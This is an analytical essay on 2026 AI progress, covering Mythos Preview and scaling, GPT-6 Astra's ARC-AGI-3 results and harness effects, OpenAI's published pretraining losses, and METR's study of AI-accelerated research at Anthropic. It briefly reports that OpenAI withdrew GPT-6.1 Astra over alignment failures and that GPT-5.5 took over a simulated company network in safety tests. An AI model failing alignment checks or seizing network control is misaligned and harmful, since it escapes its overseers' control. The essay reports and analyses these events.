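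Even if Anthropic is right about the researchers, size may still have mattered, because the company was asking only whether people or AI had done the research. Researchers may have found a better method, or they may have worked out how to train a much larger model. Greenblatt expected the gain to come largely from scaling up pretraining, improving it, or both. Some commentators went further and took Mythos Preview as proof that reports of the end of pretraining had been wrong.

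Opus 4.7 provides the best evidence for them. If Anthropic had found a trick that improves any model late in training, it had every reason to use it in Opus 4.7 too, and that model should also have risen above the trend line. But a better pretraining method helps only models trained from scratch, and Opus 4.7 may have started from an older pretrained model. Its return to the old trend is therefore equally consistent with Mythos Preview's gain coming from a larger pretraining run or from a better one. Opus 5 then reached the same level at half the price, which suggests that size soon stopped being essential. Anthropic could have applied the better method to the smaller tier, or trained Opus 5 partly on the larger model's output.

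Mythos Preview still helps to provide a comparison that GPT-4.5 did not, between a smaller and a larger model with the same reinforcement learning. If Wildeford is right to guess that their later training was similar, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview come close to that comparison, and Mythos Preview, the larger model, scored 4.8 points higher. This is a much better result for larger models than GPT-4.5's losses to small reasoning models, and it favours those who read Sutton's essay as support for larger language models. It also fits Amodei's broader reading. Neither reading predicts the timing, which depended on Anthropic's decision to train a larger model.

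## GPT-6 Astra: how the test setup changes the size of the jump

In September 2026, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI introduced its own new top tier, GPT-6 Astra. It cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times as much as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many accounts of the launch compared the two on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, on which Sol had scored 7.8% and Astra scored 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that these scores came from different harnesses, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. Astra scored 62.7% with the harness used for Sol's score.

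### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that are new to the player. At each turn the model receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and chooses one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. It must work out the rules and the goal by experiment, then apply what it has learned over several increasingly difficult levels. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out words, numbers and recognisable objects so that knowledge from training would help as little as possible. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it only if at least two of them finished it. Anyone can play 25 of the games, but ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 harder, unpublished ones.

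The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a typical person who completed the level:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

A model that completes a level in twice as many actions as the person scores 25% on it. ARC Prize stops the model at five times as many actions, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. A model that doesn't finish a level gets nothing for it and can't go on to the later levels, which count for more.

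These rules make the score very sensitive to improvement. Halving the number of actions on the same levels quadruples it. The best scores with ARC Prize's standard harness rose as follows:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | about 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

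If every game had five levels, a model could score 0.50% by matching human efficiency on the first level of about four of the 55 games and completing nothing else. Sol's run cost $25,100 and Opus 5's cost $20,700, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Astra's cost $26,098, so a larger testing budget doesn't explain the rise. The earliest scores are not perfectly comparable with the later ones, because ARC Prize reworded its standard prompt when it tested Opus 4.8, as it noted in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

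### Keeping or discarding the model's reasoning

The standard harness let the model see its earlier replies but discarded its private reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

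OpenAI changed both settings. Its harness kept the model's reasoning between turns and used compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from the harder, unpublished games.

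ARC Prize then added a harness of this kind, the Provider Adapter, and ran Astra with both. Together with OpenAI's results for Sol, this gives a comparison of the models as well as the harnesses:

| Model and games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unpublished games | 7.8% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra, unpublished games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

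Astra scored 55 points more than Sol with the standard harness and 62 points more with the other settings, even though it was playing harder games in the second comparison. The Next Web's title therefore goes too far. Astra did need the other settings to reach 99.9%, but Sol scored only 38.3% with them.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, also gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

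| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 37-point gain usually given for the harness compares the best score in each column. At equal reasoning effort, the gain ranged from 36 points at max to 80 at low. Effort hardly mattered once Astra could keep its earlier reasoning. With the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

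The 62.7% figure is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because all the models used the same minimal interface. But it partly measures how well a model takes notes. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise, written in a compact shorthand that recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans.

The 99.9% score shows what a customer can get from Astra with ordinary features of OpenAI's API. It is also the fairer score to compare with people's, because people remember why they made their last move. With the Provider Adapter and max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

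ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what frontier models can do. It did not call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and leave out much of the real world's complexity.

### A leap on one test and two points on the index

Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index by only about two points, 167 to 165. That was close to the trend line, so it was an ordinary advance for the field as a whole.

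The two results are compatible because, as Epoch AI points out, a small gain in ability changes a benchmark's score a lot where its S-shaped curve is steep. ARC-AGI-3 seems to have a steep curve. Opus 4.6 stands at 155.0 on the index and scored 0.5% on the games, while Astra stands at 167 and scored 62.7% with the same harness. An S-curve through those two points predicts about 9% for Sol, which stands at 161.1 and actually scored 7.8%. On this curve, a gain of two index points has very different effects:

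- from 155 to 157, the expected score rises from 0.5% to 1.3%;
- from 165 to 167, it rises from 39% to 63%.

Three models are too few to establish the curve, and some others don't fit it well. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5, which came out after Opus 4.6, scored only 0.43%. But the calculation shows how steady progress in general ability can look like no progress for months and then like a leap. ARC Prize noticed something similar within the games, where a frontier model generally played about as efficiently as a person once it understood how a game worked.

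Astra was still a large step for OpenAI. It scored about 6 points higher than Sol after two months, compared with the little over 2 points expected from the trend. Anthropic made a similar gain with Mythos Preview when it, like OpenAI, was catching up with the field. Both companies had added a more expensive tier, which fits the idea that a new top tier brings a one-time increase in a company's best score. But a higher price is only indirect evidence of a larger model.

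Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found less improvement. Astra scored 61 on the company's Intelligence Index at launch, The Next Web reports, the same as Sol and five points below Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Astra gave false answers much less often than Sol on a knowledge test, but did worse at banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long texts. People miss losses like these when they judge a model by its most dramatic result.

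Training for a particular kind of test can also produce a leap in scores on it. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not, with its first two benchmarks. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the benchmarks' number codes to colours, although the prompt never mentioned that code. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers deliberately made the unpublished games different from the public ones. ARC Prize reported no sign of such training in Astra, but Astra's result alone can't show how far the same skill extends beyond games.

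### Do better models make harnesses useless?

Some software developers apply the bitter lesson to everything people build around a model. In *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, Zmiev (2026) claims that the next model makes every workflow built around the current one useless. For example, reasoning models removed the need to tell a model to think step by step, and GPT-5.4 could follow a long list of tasks without a separate planning stage. He also cites an experiment with 26 sets of instructions for testing software, in which agents with no extra instructions did well above average.

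Johan Land, for example, built a system around existing models, and it scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, the static puzzle benchmark that preceded the games. Nine days later, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. If Land's system had contained lasting knowledge about how to solve the puzzles, it should have kept some advantage over a general model, at least for a while.

However, Deep Think also spends extra inference compute on each problem, so a new model can overtake a harness by doing similar work internally. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the most general ideas from harnesses will move into the models, as step-by-step reasoning did. It began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of o1. Such ideas are still useful after the move, but customers no longer have to supply them.

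Zmiev's claim holds best for harnesses that people design for a particular task. With a Duke University harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game but stayed at 0.0% on another. ARC Prize built as much human knowledge as it could into a harness for the public games, which scored 95.3%, while OpenClaw, a general agent with memory and tools, scored 5.2%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*. ARC Prize also reported that one winning program in the first round of the ARC-AGI-3 competition had its best run with all its extra machinery switched off.

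Nvidia's result doesn't show how much its harness would add on the games where Opus 5 scored 30.2%, so it isn't clearly a counterexample. The Next Web says the harness took Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists the completed levels under the public games, without standardised verification.

The Provider Adapter is better evidence against Zmiev because it made a large difference on games that its designers had not tailored it to. It also still helped the newer model. At max effort, keeping the reasoning and using compaction added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games and 36 points to Astra's on the harder ones.

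This mostly doesn't contradict Sutton, because a context manager has little human knowledge built into it. It contains nothing about grids, keys or winning, and only lets the model keep using what it has discovered. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, made a similar distinction in his response to OpenAI. He rejected harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general API settings that any customer can use.

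The standard harness isn't neutral either. Its designers chose to discard the model's private reasoning, although OpenAI trains its models to work with that reasoning available. Letting the model keep its reasoning removes an obstacle, which is different from giving a chess program a list of good moves.

Still, engineers chose when to summarise a conversation and how to keep the important parts. A model might learn to do this better, and Astra's 62.7% with only its own notes suggests that models are starting to. If later models do equally well with either harness, the context manager will have become another temporary aid. Until then, it is a general tool that makes compute more useful, and Sutton's argument is no reason to leave it out.

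### GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 models

The leading models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 were soon too close to tell them apart. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.4% on 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra. Sol's price per token was a fifth of Astra's. Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 97.5% in October. In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reached 97.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 family 100%. The page doesn't label the harness, but it shows GPT-6 at 99.95%, so these are probably Provider Adapter scores. If so, other companies' models and cheaper OpenAI models now had the skill too.

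OpenAI withdrew its planned GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, as Mowshowitz noted, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives scores on a newer version of Artificial Analysis's index, which are not comparable with the 61 at Astra's launch:

| Model | Intelligence Index, version 5.0.1 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
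| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 |

Fable 5.2 leads here although it has the lowest ARC-AGI-3 score of the three November releases. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than the old Astra had eleven weeks earlier, and cost $4.00 per task, down from $6.24. The cheaper Sol matched the old Astra at $1.01 per task, about a sixth of the cost. Much of the progress since September has therefore been in making the same ability cheaper.

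OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims larger advantages on professional work. It reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than the old Astra at less than a third of the cost, and 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2. But Mynavi News notes that Fable's result leaves out nine tasks on which another model had taken over.

Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, came out eight days after ARC Prize listed Carbon's results. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it improved only slightly on Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. Some users were more impressed. Mowshowitz quotes one who said that Neon had solved the hardest problems he could give it, which no earlier model had done. The journalist Kelsey Piper found both Carbon and Neon unbeatable at running an experiment and producing a useful analysis.

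Mowshowitz himself was less favourable about GPT-6.2 Astra. He thought it had the intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. Piper considered Astra the clear winner at writing fiction. These are impressions from a few heavy users with different needs, but like Artificial Analysis's mixed results for the first Astra, they suggest that a model can get better at the hardest problems and worse at some everyday ones.

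## OpenAI's published training losses, 2022 to 2026

Benchmark scores mix the effects of pretraining, later training, inference compute and the harness. The loss after pretraining isolates the effect of pretraining, but for years the leading companies kept it secret. On 22 November 2026, five days after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI published its figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wants developers to compare their models' losses and agree on levels that none of them will go below until they can better understand and monitor what AI does.

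The figures are for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. OpenAI tests all of them on the same held-out data, which the Hindustan Times describes as a fixed snapshot of company code. Pachocki says he chose this data set because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining.

### What the numbers mean

Log-perplexity uses natural logarithms, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Suppose a model gives the three tokens that actually follow probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. The losses on them are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the average is 1.03. Converting this back into a probability gives:

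typical probability = e^(−loss) = e^(−1.03) ≈ 36%

The result is lower than the ordinary average of 50% because the logarithm penalises bad misses heavily.

Pachocki's essay gives rounded training losses for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an unnamed model that began solving open mathematics problems. Press reports add losses for GPT-6.2 and an unreleased OpenAI model.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
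|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Unnamed model that began solving open problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| GPT-6.2 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | 0.732 | 48% |

A rise from 40% to 47% compounds with each token. For a typical passage of 100 tokens, it makes the exact text about three million times as probable (e^(100 × 0.15)). Users don't need the exact text, since there are many good ways to write the same program, but a few hundredths of loss can still matter over a long answer.

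Nobody knows the floor, the error that even a perfect predictor would make on this code. The share of the avoidable error that OpenAI has removed since GPT-4 depends heavily on it:

| Assumed floor | Avoidable error at 0.91 | Avoidable error at 0.76 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 37% |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 58% |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 71% |

Pachocki expects models to reach 0.68 to 0.70, so he must believe the floor is lower than that. He also expects the loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, with each small drop bringing a larger increase in intelligence. This makes some sense, because the remaining errors would mostly be on the hardest tokens. But it makes his measure difficult to use for forecasting, since a slower fall in the loss could then mean either slower or faster progress.

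### Three flat years and a steep fall

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the training loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The exception was the much larger GPT-4.5, whose loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, released more than a year later. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026.

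*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model.

The figure of 7.1 compares 2026 with an average over a period of very uneven progress. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, or at least 0.067 a year, and then levelled off. The rate in 2026 is at most about two and a half times the rate between those two models. It looks more like a return to large improvements after a long pause than something new in pretraining.

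The pause has several likely causes. OpenAI was short of chips for a much larger run and could improve its models more cheaply with reinforcement learning. Developers can also release a new model by adding further training to an old base model. Efficiency can improve even when the loss stays flat. GPT-4o matched the original GPT-4's loss and was much cheaper to use, but a chart of loss against time doesn't show that improvement. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

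Headlines about a pretraining plateau were thus roughly accurate for the loss of most OpenAI models released from 2023 to 2025, but their conclusion that pretraining could no longer bring improvements was wrong. Transformer reported in 2025 that researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to the old scaling trend and use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-6's compute, but the fall in loss is what one would expect if the researchers were right.

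It is still unclear whether the fall is a one-time drop or a lasting change in the rate of decline, because the steep line covers only nine months. One or two unusually good base models could produce it. If the rate of 0.156 a year continued, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old average. The unreleased model's loss of 0.732 suggests that the fall has not stopped, but its date is hard to compare with the others because the chart dates released models by their release and this one by its evaluation, and a model usually spends some time in testing before release.

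### How a smooth curve can bring sudden abilities

Researchers were arguing about the link between smooth training curves and sudden abilities long before OpenAI published its chart. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collected examples, including arithmetic, in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores could not have predicted the rise.

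Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric often creates the jump. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and that the model gets each of them right independently. A test that accepts only perfect answers then gives a very different impression from one that counts mistakes:

| Chance of getting each token right | Perfect answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
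|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

As models get larger, the average number of errors falls steadily, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the apparent jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic became smooth when they gave credit for partly correct answers. They also produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing suitable metrics.

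This explains many jumps in test scores well, but it doesn't make them unimportant. One wrong digit makes a sum wrong, and one false step invalidates a proof. For all-or-nothing tasks like these, the strict score is the one that matters to users, even though a score that gives partial credit would have provided earlier warning of the jump.

Du and colleagues (2024) offered evidence closer to Pachocki's view in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models of different sizes trained on the same kind of data and found that models with equal loss performed about equally well. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even with smoother metrics, so scoring doesn't explain every threshold. But their result holds for a fixed data mix, tokenizer and architecture, and OpenAI changed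 at least the tokenizer between GPT-4 and its later models.

The average loss can also change very little when a model improves greatly on a few important tokens. Most tokens in a program are easy to predict, such as closing brackets and the names of variables already in use. Suppose one token in a hundred requires understanding what the program does, and a new model raises the probability of the correct token there from 1% to 50%. This would be a large gain in understanding, but it would lower the average loss by only 0.01 × ln 50, or about 0.04.

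Repeated attempts at hard problems add to the effect. If a laboratory makes 10,000 attempts at open problems, each with a one in 100,000 chance of success, it will probably solve none. If the chance rises to one in 1,000, it can expect about ten successes. Nearly every attempt still fails, but it looks to observers as though the model has suddenly learned to do research.

### Testing the thresholds

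Pachocki connects particular abilities with particular losses. GPT-3.5, with a loss of 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could use a chain of thought productively, which led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. Models with losses below 0.8 brought what he calls "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. He expects more such abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be.

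The early part of this history supports him. Loss fell from 0.99 to 0.91 with GPT-4, which led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for much more than three months. But the long period of nearly flat loss that followed is a serious problem for any simple link between loss and capability. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's scores rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 153.3 for GPT-5.2 while loss barely improved.

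The steep fall in 2026 doesn't match the index well either. OpenAI's scores rose 6.2 points in the six months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3 Codex, then about 11 points in the seven months to GPT-6 Astra. The yearly rate therefore rose from about 12 points to 18 or 19. This increase may reflect better pretraining, but it is far from sevenfold, and errors of a few points in the scores could account for much of it.

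Pachocki answers that pretraining creates abilities and later training brings them out. He acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. On this view, OpenAI spent 2023 to 2025 bringing out abilities that GPT-4's pretraining had already created. Raschka similarly says that pretraining supplies knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

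Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They gathered results on six benchmarks for about 7,000 versions of mostly open models. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of fully trained models exceed, then checked whether this limit held for later generations of models.

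It did on four of the six benchmarks, to within 2 percentage points. These tested broad knowledge, science and certain kinds of reasoning. On them, later training seems to bring a model up to a limit set by its pretraining, much as Pachocki suggests. Scores on the knowledge tests were close to that limit even before later training. But on hard mathematics problems, the limit kept rising for models with the same pretraining compute. Mathematics is Pachocki's main example of an ability that a lower loss unlocked, yet it is where better later training has clearly made a difference of its own.

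The study is a limited test of his claim because it measures pretraining by compute instead of loss, and its headline estimates are for 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 used. Capabilities could still change at a loss of 0.76 in a way that smaller models cannot show. The study's curves were smooth S-shapes, which can look sudden only where they are steep.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are a closer comparison because their losses are similar. METR estimated a time horizon of only about 30 minutes for GPT-4.5, while GPT-5.5 twice took over a simulated company network in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Pretraining loss alone can't explain that difference. GPT-5.5 also seems to have succeeded with a loss above the 0.8 threshold, since Microsoft's comparison suggests that even the later GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly above it.

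The greatest weakness of the thresholds is that Pachocki identified them after the abilities had appeared. He says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Whatever a model can do at a loss of 0.69, someone will be able to say afterwards that the ability belongs to that value. In a real test, researchers would name the ability first and give models with different losses the same later training, tools and time.

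### The mathematics results of 2026

Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving open mathematics problems to its models for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76 and began to get groundbreaking results. Staff watched solutions to questions they had long thought about appear one after another in a single Slack thread. He doesn't give the number of attempts, the inference compute for each problem or the previous model's success rate. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether the model's ability jumped or improved just enough to solve a few problems that earlier models had failed to solve.

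OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement claimed a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, and said that Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, obtained almost the same score. This is good independent evidence of great mathematical skill, but the benchmark's problems have known answers, so a high score can't confirm that a model has discovered anything new.

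Software is the best check so far on the new results. The Next Web reported in October that OpenAI had published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. A Lean proof rules out most hidden mistakes in the argument, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result is new and important. OpenAI acknowledged that the papers without Lean proofs could contain errors.

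Full acceptance by mathematicians takes longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute will consider a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem only after it has been published and then scrutinized for at least two years, so no claim made in 2026 can have met that standard yet. Treating all 722 papers as established discoveries would be a mistake, but so would dismissing them all, because a verified proof is valid whoever or whatever wrote it.

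None of these checks shows that lower loss caused the breakthrough. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of what happened but asks how much of the connection exists because everything about these models improves over time. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on reinforcement learning and alignment as well as pretraining, so something other than the lower loss may have caused the breakthrough.

### Could the shape of the curve be an artefact?

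Toby Ord, whose analysis found low returns to reinforcement learning, worried in a post on X that the curve's shape might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits to using only a small amount of held-out data. A small sample is less of a problem for comparing models than for measuring any one of them, since all the models are tested on the same tokens. But the sample may not represent programming in general, let alone intelligence.

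The age of the code could matter more. If the snapshot is recent, a newer model's training data will include the programming libraries and styles in it, while GPT-4's could not have. OpenAI's own models may also have written some of that code, which would make it easier for later models to predict. Either effect could make the loss drop suddenly once newer material entered the training data. OpenAI could test this by publishing losses on code from several years.

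Developers can also lower the loss on code by training on more of it. Raschka says companies still adjust the share of code in their training data. Pachocki warns that, conversely, loss on code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. Some of the fall in 2026 may therefore come from a greater emphasis on programming. Results on general text would help to settle this, and Pachocki says such tests should still be informative.

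Another concern is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, whereas GPT-4o used o200k, and that the chart may not correct for this. When tokens are longer, a text contains fewer of them, but each is harder to predict. If a model has a total loss of 910 over a text of 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.91 per token. If a new tokenizer divides the same text into 950 tokens, an equally good model has a loss of about 0.96 per token. It would look worse, by almost a third of the whole fall from 0.91 to 0.76.

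Without a correction, such a change would hide some of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and make the flat stretch look flatter than it was. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes solves the problem:

bits per byte = total loss ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)

If the text in the example is 4,000 bytes long, both models score 0.33, as they should.

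Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, recommends this measure for comparisons between companies. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he also reported the first outside figure on OpenAI's own test data: a loss of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, about the same as for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He considers the two losses directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer.

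Another company's model also scores far below GPT-4's 0.91, so the fall is less likely to be peculiar to OpenAI. The code's age could still have an effect, since Microsoft trained its model in August and September 2026. The companies also aren't fully independent, because Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Anthropic had not published comparable figures by the end of November. Mowshowitz thinks securities rules following its stock-market listing may have prevented it from doing so before 14 December.

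According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind have warned that a low loss does not prove accuracy, and this is true even of a perfectly fair loss. Suppose two models must choose between two possible tokens. The first always gives the right token a probability of 55%, so it is always right, and its loss is 0.60. The second gives the right token a probability of 95% four-fifths of the time and 40% otherwise. It is wrong a fifth of the time, but its loss is only 0.22 because it is much more confident when it is right. Confidence alone is unlikely to explain large differences in loss between generations of models, but it might explain small ones.

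### Compute, research and automation

If most of the fall in 2026 is real, its cause is still unclear. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation, though he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. OpenAI knows its own work better than outsiders do, but it published no breakdown that anyone could check, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from larger runs.

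Microsoft's model has a lower loss than GPT-4, and most of the difference probably came from better methods, better data or a larger share of code. Exame, which calls the model MAI-Base-2, reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them for each token. Microsoft trained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in 38 days. If each chip does two and a half times the work of an H100, the run took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or two and a half times GPT-4's compute. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05 and a floor of 0.5, that increase alone would lower GPT-4's loss only to about 0.89, but Microsoft reached 0.819.

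This fits the bitter lesson better than it fits the belief that size is what matters. Pachocki describes AI development as training a predictor on huge amounts of data and then drawing out its abilities, which is about as close to Sutton's general methods as a language-model developer could get. Sutton would object that predicting human code is still imitation. The mathematics results weaken that objection if the solutions are new, but they don't remove it, because the models were also trained with reinforcement learning, as he recommends.

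Pachocki expects the next large change to come from AI doing the research on pretraining. He thinks that as soon as 2027 it could produce many discoveries in quick succession, as he saw happen in mathematics. He acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments, which weakens the comparison, since a new idea about pretraining may need a costly training run before anyone knows whether it works. But he argues that researchers in the field have often missed simple insights for years, so a system that finds such ideas could speed up progress even with limited chips.

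## METR's inquiry at Anthropic: one jump or a faster trend

Pachocki's forecast depends on AI speeding up AI research, and METR had just tried to measure that effect at another company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed the company's researchers. On 5 November they reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI in the research. If they are right, Mythos Preview was part of a faster trend, not just a single jump.

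### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of its efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures on training compute, and its spending on AI agents. METR also saw staff surveys and held about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the results. METR believed they knew more about the question than anyone else at Anthropic, but they were also employees of the company it was studying.

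METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose that some of them depended on the removed material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full. He said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

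Publishing all the evidence might not settle the question. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, includes METR's warning that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

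There are some reasons to trust that judgement. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to models and tokens to run them. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they had not set out to confirm one.

### Two estimates of the speed-up

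METR estimated the change from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, then made a broader judgement from everything it had seen.

| Basis | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on Anthropic's index since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9× | 1.5–2.8× (95% interval) |
| METR's judgement for October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2× | about 1.3–3× |

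The first estimate is that Anthropic gained as much in the past year as in the two years before. The second estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a clear measure of success. Most METR staff on the project supported it, but some disagreement remained.

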